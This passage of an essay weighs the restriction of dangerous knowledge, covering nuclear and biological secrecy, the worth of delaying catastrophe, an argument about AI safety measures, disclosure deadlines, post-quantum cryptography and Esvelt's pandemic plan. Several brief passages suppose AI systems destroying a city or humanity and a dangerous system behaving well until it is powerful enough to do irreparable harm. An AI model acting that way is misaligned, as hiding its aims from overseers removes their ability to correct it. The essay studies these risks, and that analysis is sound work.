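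Bostrom thinks trying to restrict the papers may have been counterproductive, because the public argument drew more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. He is probably right about the attention, since papers on flu transmission between ferrets rarely make the front pages. Specialists able to repeat the experiments would have read the papers anyway, so if the attention increased the danger, it was more plausibly because less expert people learned from the dispute which line of research to watch.

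The botulinum case of 2013 drew less publicity, and the delay had a clearer use. The sequence became public in less than two years, after other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin worked, which removed the reason for secrecy. Openness might have led to that finding sooner.

The most ambitious recent attempt concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that there might be nothing in nature to keep it in check. They asked researchers not to try to create one and funders not to pay for the work.

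The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages, although doing so publicized the danger. This was reasonable because they thought making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large effort by skilled people, so funders and regulators could learn of the danger long before anyone could make one. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine and harmless by themselves. As far as anyone knows, nobody has made a mirror bacterium since the warning, but nobody expected one by now, so the restraint has not yet been properly tested.

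### When bans hold

Sandberg's three conditions that help a ban work are large and visible facilities, little demand, and a single body in charge. Encryption controls met none of them. This is unsurprising, because Sandberg drew the conditions from examples that included encryption, secret patents and nuclear weapons. The other cases are a fairer test.

Fission research is a good test of whether a single decision-maker helps, because the field and most of the physicists were the same in 1939 and 1940. The 1939 pact needed the agreement of every laboratory and failed when one refused. Breit's committee succeeded in 1940 by controlling what American journals printed, but the war had also made people more willing to cooperate. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. A single decision-maker may therefore succeed only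 if most people accept the need for one.

No single body controlled the publication of the H5N1 papers. Two journals, two governments, an advisory board and the World Health Organization all had a say. Many scientists wanted the papers, though hardly anyone wanted a pandemic, so Sandberg's second condition has to cover demand for the knowledge as well as demand for the harm it could do. He thinks bans on human cloning have worked because few people want to clone anyone. Demand for mirror bacteria may also be low, because most of the medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which don't require a living mirror cell. Mirror bacteria also meet the first condition for now, though no single body could enforce a ban.

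GCHQ's secret met the condition of central control almost perfectly, yet outsiders caught up within a few years because central control binds only the people under it. Sandberg's conditions concern bans on technologies, and anyone applying them to secrets should add the condition that few capable outsiders are working on the same problem. By that standard, mathematics that many universities study is a poor candidate for secrecy, and a surprising result from a rare bacterial strain is a much better one.

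A restriction can fail to keep knowledge secret and still limit its use, as happened with nuclear weapons. Sandberg observes that the general secrets got out, but governments could still control raw materials, processes and key components. He thinks political pressure has done even more than legal restrictions to keep the number of nuclear states small.

### Secrets that never came out

Bostrom points out that successful self-censorship might leave no public trace, and his point applies to all of these cases. We know only about secrets that leaked, that someone rediscovered, or that their owners chose to reveal.

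Judging secrets only by those that have come out can make them look much less durable than they are. Suppose many secrets began 50 years ago, each has the same chance of coming out in any year, and they last 50 years on average. By now, 63 percent would be public, having lasted only 21 years on average. A historian who knew only of these would underestimate the average for all the secrets by more than half.

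GCHQ's early work on cryptography shows that historians can miss cases of secrecy. They would have had no reason to count this one if the agency had not opened its files in 1997. The United States also still issues secrecy orders on patent applications. Gross reports 1,171 new orders between 2005 and 2015, and outsiders can't tell whether those cover anything important.

But the record may also make restriction look more effective than it is. People seldom try to restrict knowledge that is obviously about to come out, so the known attempts may be the ones with better chances of success. A long silence does not prove that restriction worked, either. Perhaps nobody else was interested, or a foreign laboratory found the same thing and kept it secret too. The secret may also have been stolen without its owners noticing, as when the Soviet project read American secrets for years before Washington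 knew.

Selection bias is therefore a reason to be uncertain about how long restrictions last, but it doesn't justify assuming that many secret successes exist. It matters least for Gross's patent study, because he worked from government lists that included most of the secret applications, regardless of what happened to them later. His result is also one of the more favourable to restriction.

### How long the delays lasted and what people did with them

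| Case | Who was to be kept from it | Length of delay | How it ended | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Germany and other dictatorships | A few weeks | The French team published | None |
| American fission research, from 1940 | Everyone outside the project | Up to five years | Spies, then official publication | Building the bomb |
| Atomic bomb | Soviet Union | Four years | Spying and Soviet research | Little; talks on control failed |
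| Wartime patents | Enemies and the public | Up to five years | The government cancelled the orders | Fighting the war |
| Public-key cryptography | Everyone outside a few agencies | Two to seven years | Others rediscovered it | Little, as far as anyone knows |
| Strong encryption | Foreign users | Almost none for the methods, years for some products | Code spread on paper and online | Probably easier eavesdropping |
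| Hydrogen bomb design | The public | 28 years, including about eight months after the court order | Amateurs worked it out | None during the court case |
| H5N1 papers | Anyone who might misuse them | About six months | The advisory board changed its mind | New rules for risky research |
| Botulinum sequence | Anyone who might misuse it | Less than two years | An existing antitoxin worked | Testing the antitoxin |
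| Mirror bacteria | Everyone | Two years so far | Still in force | Discussing where to draw the line |

Most of the restrictions that had any effect lasted between six months and seven years. Delays of that length matter mainly when a defence is almost ready. The cases therefore support the third premise, that restriction keeps knowledge from people for a time, but give little support to plans that need secrecy to last for generations. The main exception is the hydrogen bomb, whose design stayed hidden longest from people who could not have built one anyway.

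The people who gained time clearly used it as they had intended in only two of the ten cases, American fission research from 1940 and the wartime patents. Both were part of a war effort with money, staff and an urgent need to win, which in the case of fission meant building the dangerous weapon first. The H5N1 and botulinum delays led to modest safety work, and such work on mirror bacteria has only begun.

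The botulinum case comes closest to a delay that helped protect people, because laboratories had a specific question to answer and the means to answer it. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted more than twice as long, but the government had no agreed plan for using that time and expected to have many more years.

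## Whether delay is worth having if catastrophe comes in the end

Governments and scientists have often gained time by keeping a secret and then made little use of that time. A critic of premise 4 can therefore ask what delay is worth if it prevents nothing. The premise is hardest to defend when the catastrophe is certain and restriction only postpones it. If delay is worth having even then, its value doesn't depend on anyone using the time well.

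### Ten more years of life

Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, and a restriction delays it by ten years. Eight billion people would then live up to ten years longer, or about 80 billion years of life in total. About 60 million people die each year from ordinary causes, so the people alive at the start would gain closer to 77 billion years. About 130 million people are born each year, and those born during the delay would add another six or seven billion. A smaller catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would kill about 1.2 billion people, and the same delay would give them roughly 12 billion more years.

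Medicine also only postpones death, yet treating a heart attack at 50 is worthwhile even if the patient will die of something else at 80. Extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths, because a patient leaves behind a family and a society, whereas extinction leaves nothing. But extinction comes with or without the delay, so it doesn't make the ten years less valuable. The years might be worth less if everybody knew the date and stopped having children or making plans, but nobody knows in advance when a secret will leak or what someone will do with it.

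Delaying a catastrophe lets people live longer and allows more people to be born, but it also raises the death toll. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so a catastrophe delayed by ten years would kill 8.7 billion people instead of eight billion. Counting deaths instead of years of life therefore makes delay look harmful, even though everyone dies eventually with or without the delay.

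### The people alive at the later date

Bostrom writes that even if devastation is unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen further in the future, when they and their loved ones may be dead anyway. Acting on this preference might seem selfish. If a restriction moved the catastrophe from this century to the next, hardly anyone alive today would die in it, but other people would. Bostrom adds in a note that those people might prefer it to have happened before they were born, so that it wouldn't affect them.

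Their complaint faces the non-identity problem, which Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Who comes into existence depends on which sperm fertilizes which egg, which in turn depends on exactly when people conceive. Any event that changes how people live therefore soon changes who is born. If the catastrophe had come a century earlier, the people who die in the later one would almost certainly never have existed. So they can't say that an earlier catastrophe would have been better for them, unless their lives were so bad that never living would have been better.

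This is a problem because some choices seem wrong even though they leave no particular person worse off. A government might use up a country's resources and leave later generations poor. Its policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people in those generations would not have existed under a thriftier government. Most people would still say the government did wrong. One explanation is that we should compare how well things go for whoever exists in each case, even if they are different people.

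Delay is worth having by either of two standards, provided the later catastrophe is no worse than the earlier one would have been. If all that matters is whether particular people are better or worse off, delay is good because it benefits those alive now and makes nobody worse off. If we compare outcomes regardless of who is in them, a later catastrophe is better than an earlier one because more people will have lived before it.

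For a short delay, the non-identity problem hardly arises. With a delay of ten years, about 7.4 billion of the 8.7 billion victims would already have been alive at the earlier date, and each of them would have gained ten years of life. Only the children under ten would not have existed without the delay.

### How much the delay is worth on different moral views

The value of ten extra years looks small compared with the value of humanity's whole future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10^13 stars that includes our galaxy. With ten billion people around each star, the population would be 10^23. Each second of delay in settling the region would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

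Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, since one percent of a billion years is ten million years.

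The same comparison shows how much postponing a catastrophe is worth. The table gives the reduction in the chance of extinction that would be worth as much as a ten-year postponement. It assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average (Bostrom's figure) and that a surviving humanity would last a billion years.

| Whose lives count | Reduction in the chance of extinction worth as much as a ten-year delay |
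|---|---|
| People alive now | About 25 percentage points |
| Everyone who might live on Earth | One in 100 million |
| Everyone who might live in the Virgo Supercluster | About one in 10^21 |

A ten-year delay is a great benefit if only present people count, because it gives them about a quarter of the time that extinction would otherwise take from them. If future generations count equally, the benefit of that decade is tiny compared with the benefit of even a very small increase in the chance of survival.

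A common reply to *Astronomical Waste* is that settling other stars may be impossible, and that we think otherwise only because nobody has seriously tried. If that is right, the bottom row of the table drops out, but the middle row still applies because it assumes only that people stay on Earth. To avoid Bostrom's conclusion, a critic also has to doubt that humanity would last long on Earth, give future lives much less weight, or refuse to let tiny changes in probability outweigh large and certain benefits. Many people are tempted to refuse when the change is one in 10^21.

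People can care more about the chance of survival than about time even if they ignore the far future. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi whose driver offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If each passenger has 40 years left, the risk shortens their life by almost five months on average, so refusing is easy.

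If the catastrophe is certain, however, the far future is lost whatever anyone does. Even someone who cares mainly about future generations should then want the extra years, because they are all that can be gained. Delay looks unimportant compared with the far future only when people could do something else that changes the final outcome.

Delay can also harm people alive today if the restriction holds back useful technology. Bostrom calls one version of this concern the "bleeding world hypothesis". People are dying of old age and suffering in ways that more advanced technology might prevent. In *Astronomical Waste*, he argues that anyone who cares a lot about those alive now should want rapid progress, because it might extend their lives enormously. This concern doesn't count much against withholding a method of mass killing, but it would count against a restriction that also delayed medical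 research by ten years.

### The doomed rock climber

So far we have assumed that the later catastrophe is no worse than the earlier one. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue against delay on the opposite assumption, that the later catastrophe would be worse. The three philosophers write about measures to make AI safe, but an argument of the same form could apply to secrecy.

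They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. If she falls now she may break some bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. Certain failure. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
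2. Getting worse. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Comparison. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if there are safety measures than if there are none.
4. Common decency. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't introduce safety measures. The premises concern averages, so it doesn't matter that a particular later failure might be mild. There might be spikes and pillows on the ground below the climber, but a higher fall is still worse on average.

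Cappelen and colleagues call the conclusion surprising and counterintuitive, and present the argument as a puzzle for people who favour AI safety work, who must say which premise they reject. They don't object to safety measures in general, since locking a front door doesn't help anyone develop more dangerous burglars and sterilizing surgical instruments doesn't make the instruments more powerful.

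### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the replies into three classes. Optimists reject the first premise, because they think people can keep AI safe. But it isn't enough for safety measures to make disasters rarer, since this also gives AI longer to grow more powerful before the next one. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will:

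- Bottlenecking. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches.
- The perfection barrier. Near-perfect safety needs very fine control, but a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Hitting the innermost tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.
- Equilibrium fluctuation. Even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases danger, the balance will vary, and one bad period could be enough. The longer it takes to arrive, the more powerful AI will be.

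Mitigation limits the damage when a failure happens, as a net under the climber would, so it targets the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They doubt that it can deal with a final catastrophe, because undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. Mitigation could also delay failures and so make them larger. They allow one exception, which they compare to handles fixed to the cliff. The handles would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth having.

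Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but point out that later failures matter too. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the terrorist's first attack would then kill 15 times as many people. They answer that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. Losing the village would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the attack on the town by more than about 7 percentage points.

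Other holists say that the benefits of AI before the catastrophe could outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can predict those benefits with much confidence, because powerful AI could also make people's lives worse. The case for restricting knowledge to delay a catastrophe is less speculative, since it relies on ordinary life continuing for a few more years.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon* objects that the main safety measure people are asking for is to pause or stop AI development, which is more like asking the climber to stay where she is than handing her chalk.

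The argument also doesn't show that an inevitable catastrophe should come sooner. Cappelen and colleagues treat it as a drawback if safety measures bring such a catastrophe forward, for example by attracting investment that speeds up AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, likewise write in a preprint of *AI Survival Stories* that if every way of surviving fails, people should try to lengthen the time before the end. The climber argument therefore counts against delaying smaller disasters that would otherwise come first, but not against delaying the final one.

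### Whether the argument applies to restricted knowledge

The first premise is plausible for only some dangerous knowledge. A leak becomes a failure only if somebody uses the knowledge successfully. The hydrogen bomb design published in 1979, for example, has not led to a bomb as far as anyone knows. The premise is more plausible for an easy method with no possible defence, because anyone who learns it could use it. The premise is also easier to accept than the certainty of extinction, because an event that kills 10,000 people would satisfy it.

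The second premise, that later failures are worse, depends on the kind of danger. Cappelen and colleagues note that it stops being true once the climber is high enough for any fall to kill her. A method that could already kill everyone can't kill more people in ten years, except those born in the meantime. Releasing a particular pathogen may even do less harm later, because the pathogen stays much the same while vaccines and hospitals may improve. An attack on computer systems could become more damaging, because power, water and hospitals may come to depend more on computers. If the restriction covers what an AI model can tell its users, a later failure could also be worse, because later models may contain far more knowledge.

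A secret method may do more harm if it leaks later, even if the method hasn't changed. The number of people capable of using it tends to grow, so a leak in ten years might immediately put it within reach of thousands of people instead of dozens. This is the best reason to think that restriction could make a first disaster worse, but it has to be weighed against any progress on defences in the same years.

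Whether the third premise holds depends largely on the form of restriction. Redacting the most dangerous details of a paper may prevent a small disaster while research continues towards more dangerous results. Vetted access can have the same effect by making risky research look safe enough to continue. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked people not to seek the knowledge at all, which doesn't help anyone reach a more dangerous stage.

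Restriction also rarely replaces a small disaster with a large one. Several groups may be looking for different methods of attack, and stopping one doesn't make the others more capable. If one of the others later carries out a larger attack, it would have done so anyway.

The fourth premise is harder to accept for restricted knowledge than for the climber. Someone who refuses her chalk only has to do nothing. A scientist who discovers a moderately dangerous method would have to publish it to bring about the smaller disaster early, expecting thousands of people to die, and could keep it secret by doing nothing. Many people who would refuse the chalk would not publish the method, even if they believed that publishing it would save more lives later. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some moral philosophers reject the fourth premise as a general rule, but think it would be a bit desperate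 to rely on this to escape the argument.

### Whether small disasters teach

The one serious reason remaining to let a smaller disaster happen is that people might learn from it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate the idea with an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety measure stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development goes on. In 2040 a more powerful system gets around the same safety measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the world might have banned such systems in time.

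Societies have sometimes learned from disasters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, which ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which injured nobody but made it much harder to build reactors. But cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and the world has banned neither cars nor polluting machines. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a disaster is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if the technology clearly caused it, and if a small design change could not easily have prevented it.

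Scientists still dispute the cause of the 1977 influenza pandemic, so it is hard to draw a lesson from it. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 offered a clearer lesson, because somebody had obviously misused a pathogen. Bostrom notes that controlling access to dangerous pathogens has become more important since then, and that American institutions must now assess the staff who handle them. But he also points out that people can still look for a country with weaker rules.

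Would-be attackers can learn from a disaster too. A successful biological attack could prove that a method works, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb, even if most attackers had ignored that method. An accident in which an AI system acts against its users' wishes is less of a problem in this way, because other people may not want to repeat it. A small disaster with a pathogen may also grow, since an infection can spread far from where it started.

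Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object to relying on AI accidents as warnings. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary. Companies could explain away a small accident as a technical fault, while a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it is powerful enough to do irreparable harm, leaving no warning at all. They would rather use public anger about job losses from automation to win support for a ban.

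In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them when someone could be expected to step in. They want people to be ready to push for a ban if an accident happens anyway. Taken this way, their proposal is compatible with restriction, because a government can keep a dangerous method secret and still prepare laws to pass quickly after a disaster elsewhere.

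People can sometimes learn about a danger without a disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. Scientists were able to warn about mirror bacteria without even a near miss, because they could work out the danger from what they already knew about immune systems. Such warnings come before anyone is killed, though they may persuade fewer people than a disaster would.

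### How certain the catastrophe is

Delay is hardest to justify if catastrophe is certain, but the main writers in this debate don't claim that it is. Bostrom writes that even the vulnerable world hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed", because stronger policing and global governance could protect it. Cappelen and colleagues consider it implausible to be completely sure that AI will destroy humanity, since a very powerful system might ignore people, much as people mostly ignore ants.

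Estimates of the danger from AI also vary widely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive it over the next few thousand years. Progress might stall for scientific reasons, the world might ban dangerous research, AI systems might not want to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. If each has a 10 percent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 66 percent. That falls to about 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance of working, and to one in 10,000 if each has a 90 percent chance.

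They consider a risk of at least 5 percent hard to avoid. But in reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung, they accept that their method gives an upper bound, because humanity might survive in a way they haven't listed. Svarc argues that they also haven't shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity.

Even slight doubt that catastrophe is certain can change the value of a delay, because a delay can lower the chance of catastrophe whenever a defence might arrive in time. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that no defence is possible and catastrophe is certain. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, suppose a ten-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 33 to 27 percent, as in the earlier example with a protection rate of 2 percent a year. The delay then prevents catastrophe in only 0.06 percent of all cases.

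For a person alive now with 40 years left, the 0.06 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe adds about nine days of life on average, while the postponement itself adds up to ten years. Someone who cares only about people alive now therefore has good reason to want the delay even if it prevents nothing. But if humanity could last a billion years on Earth without the catastrophe, the same chance adds 600,000 years of human history on average. So for someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live, most of the delay's value comes from the small chance that the catastrophe isn't certain after all.

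## Delay as time to build protection

Delaying a catastrophe gives people extra years of life, and in that time the vulnerability might also close, as Bostrom puts it, usually because somebody has developed affordable protection. Even if it stays open, police and international institutions might become good enough to stop anyone from exploiting it.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom calls the general policy *differential technological development*. It means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Withholding dangerous knowledge is one way to slow the dangerous technologies.

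The policy can work even if the technology completion conjecture is true, because people can still influence which technologies come first. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and a defence against it in 2050, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year in between. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 10 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by five years cuts this to about 5 percent, and also bringing the defence forward by five years removes the risk from the gap between them.

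If protection can't come before the danger, Bostrom wants to keep the gap between them short, so that the world can get through it with other countermeasures or luck. The risk builds up for as long as the gap lasts, so shortening the gap by even a month can help.

The order of inventions depends a lot on chance. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. That is optimistic, since Europeans would also have had to vaccinate the people they were conquering, but the example shows how much the order can matter.

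To change the order deliberately, people have to know which technologies are dangerous, and even professionals can get this wrong. Sandberg recounts that in the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

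### Safety, defence and substitutes

Sandberg divides protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology. For example, the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its cause. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of fossil fuels, provide the same benefit with less risk. They can also help keep dangerous knowledge secret, because researchers who have a safer way to get what they want have less reason to rediscover the dangerous one.

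Governments have sometimes greatly sped up a technology. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He finds solar power a more useful precedent. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number sold doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent.

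According to Sandberg, a protective technology is a good candidate for this kind of support if it acts directly on the cause of the problem, if people can agree on whether it works, and if it improves on something that already exists. It should also be cheap and easy to spread. Neglected fields are promising because the first research in a field often teaches the most.

The unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when funding protective work, since a useful project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 20 percent chance of recognizing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89 percent. Scientists also resist new funding less than they resist a ban. But a funder can just as easily back something dangerous in the belief that it is protective, so the advantage depends on funders being able to tell protective projects from dangerous ones.

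### Keeping the choice open

A scientist can't take back a published result, so waiting preserves the choice of whether to publish. This is valuable if the scientist expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose a biologist thinks that publishing a method has an 80 percent chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 20 percent chance of doing harm worth 30. Publishing now is worth 8 − 6 = 2 units on average. If the biologist could find out within a year whether the method is safe to publish, and the delay would reduce the good from 10 units to 9, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 units on average, because the biologist would publish only if the method turned out to be safe.

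Esvelt faced a choice like this in 2013, when he thought of a way to build a gene drive with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to far more offspring than normal inheritance allows, so it can spread from a few laboratory organisms through a whole wild species. It might help eradicate malaria, but it could also make a wild population collapse. Esvelt told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage, because a gene drive takes many generations to spread, sequencing reveals it easily, and a second drive can overwrite it. He and his colleagues reported their first laboratory test only because the overwriting had worked.

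Esvelt wants other biologists to decide in a similar way. If defence already has the advantage, they can publish. If a countermeasure looks feasible but doesn't exist yet, they should keep the threat secret while they develop one with funders they trust. If no countermeasure looks feasible, they should say nothing and look for a safer way to achieve the original research goal. This relies heavily on one person's judgement, and an inventor may be too optimistic about an invention's safety, so it would be better if trusted outsiders checked the decision.

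The argument for waiting fails if nobody learns anything from the delay. A biologist who knows no more after a year and publishes anyway gets only 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 units, less than from publishing at once. Waiting is still worth about 4.6 units even if there is a 50 percent risk that somebody else will publish. It does real damage if attackers discover the method during that year and defenders don't.

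Withholding can also cause irreversible losses. If the method would lead to a new treatment, some patients will die before they can get it. A warning can come too late, as it might have if the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had waited until they were certain. A temporary secret can become permanent if nobody has the job of reviewing it.

### Software flaws and deadlines

Computer security researchers routinely keep newly found flaws secret temporarily, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and publishes the details after the maker has written a patch. Esvelt contrasts this with biology, where the custom is to warn the world at once.

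He describes the rule as keeping a threat secret until an effective patch is ready, but many researchers set a deadline and publish when it expires, whether or not a patch is ready. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, settled on 90 days. In 2021, if a patch came out within the deadline, the team began waiting 30 days after its release to publish the technical details, so that users could install it.

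Disclosure deadlines exist because a company that knows a flaw will stay secret has little reason to hurry, while its customers remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. If others would discover the flaw at a rate of 50 percent a year, the chance that someone finds it is about 12 percent within 90 days and 39 percent within a year. Publishing a patch doesn't end the danger, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

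The same system would not work for a pandemic virus. A software company can usually fix its own product and send the patch to millions of computers within days, and if it misses the deadline, the harm from publication is usually bearable. A way to start a pandemic should stay secret even if the vaccine is late. Biologists could still set fixed dates, for example by requiring a funder to review each secret every year and report what defenders have done about it.

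### Encryption that can withstand quantum computers

Sandberg calls the move to quantum-resistant encryption a clear example of differential technological development. Much of the encryption that protects online communication depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Cryptographers are replacing this encryption before anyone is known to have such a machine.

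Defenders have had this opportunity only because quantum computers are very hard to build. Secrecy played no part, since the mathematician Peter Shor published the method of attack in 1994. The example therefore supports premise 4, that time is worth having, but not premise 3, that restriction provides it. It also shows how slow protection can be even when the danger is public knowledge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024, thirty years after Shor's paper.

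Organizations then have to install post-quantum cryptography. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in NIST's guide *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, list network protocols, software libraries, hardware and the systems that issue digital certificates among the things that need attention. The US government set a 2035 deadline for its agencies to finish. A 2026 executive order moved the deadline up to 2030, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, or to 2031, according to Coker (2026) in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. Google aims to finish its own transition by 2029.

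*OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to switch to quantum-resistant encryption in phases and submit their plans. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that after 2030, NIST will deprecate the two main older families of public-key encryption at every approved key size. By "deprecate", NIST means that people may still use them but must accept some risk.

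The change has to be complete well before a powerful quantum computer exists, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them later. If a message sent in 2030 with the old encryption has to stay secret for ten years, it is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before 2040.

The new methods might also have weaknesses, and AI has begun to find some. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. No production system was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because cryptographers were still weighing many candidates. A flaw found at that stage does much less damage than one found after a billion devices depend on the scheme.

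A later discovery concerned standards that people have already begun to use. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new results about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie NIST's two main quantum-resistant standards. Two weeks later the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Using the new attack against the current standards would require a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. But the attack shows that longer keys would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects others to improve it soon.

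The CIRG cryptographers still recommend continuing the switch to the new encryption, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption far more easily. They also advise combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that people can replace a broken method quickly. Otto reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged faster progress and gave similar advice about making encryption replaceable. A defence that people expect to replace is more useful than one they have to trust forever, especially if AI keeps finding new attacks.

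### Esvelt's plan for pandemics

Esvelt's 2022 plan, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, is the most detailed proposal for using restriction to gain time. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would each be able to start a new pandemic alone, and that a virus released in several airports would spread faster than anyone could distribute a vaccine. The plan therefore relies mainly on protection that works against any virus and that governments can prepare in advance.

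To create the delay, Esvelt proposes a treaty like the ban on nuclear tests. It would forbid the small group of experiments that can show whether a virus is likely to cause a pandemic and leave other research alone. He would also make institutions liable if research they disclosed led to a catastrophe, for example one with ten million or more deaths, and require them to insure against that liability so that insurers would have to price the risk. Finally, he would have every supplier of synthetic DNA screen its orders. He estimates that this could cut unauthorized access to dangerous sequences more than a hundredfold.

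A detection system would sequence all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater from airports and aircraft, and look for anything that grows exponentially. Because this doesn't require knowing what to look for, it could reveal a slow, silent infection like HIV before it had spread widely. Esvelt estimates that a reliable system would cost about two billion dollars a year.

For defence, Esvelt wants comfortable, highly protective respirators for the workers who keep food, water, power, health care and policing going, roughly a tenth of the US population. He also wants ultraviolet lamps that kill viruses in the air of occupied rooms, using wavelengths that barely penetrate skin or eyes. He reports that a small dose of this light removes about 90 percent of the pathogens in air or on surfaces, and a second dose removes 90 percent of the rest. But in 2022 nobody had tested how well the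 lamps prevented infections among people, and the cheap version he hoped for required light-emitting diodes at least 50 times as efficient as existing ones.

Four years later, the delaying part of the plan has made some progress. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development ended DEEP VZN, a programme to look for dangerous viruses in wild animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. He also told officials to revise the 2024 rules on screening DNA orders. A government can reverse decisions like these much more easily than leave a treaty, and no treaty of the kind Esvelt proposed seems to exist.

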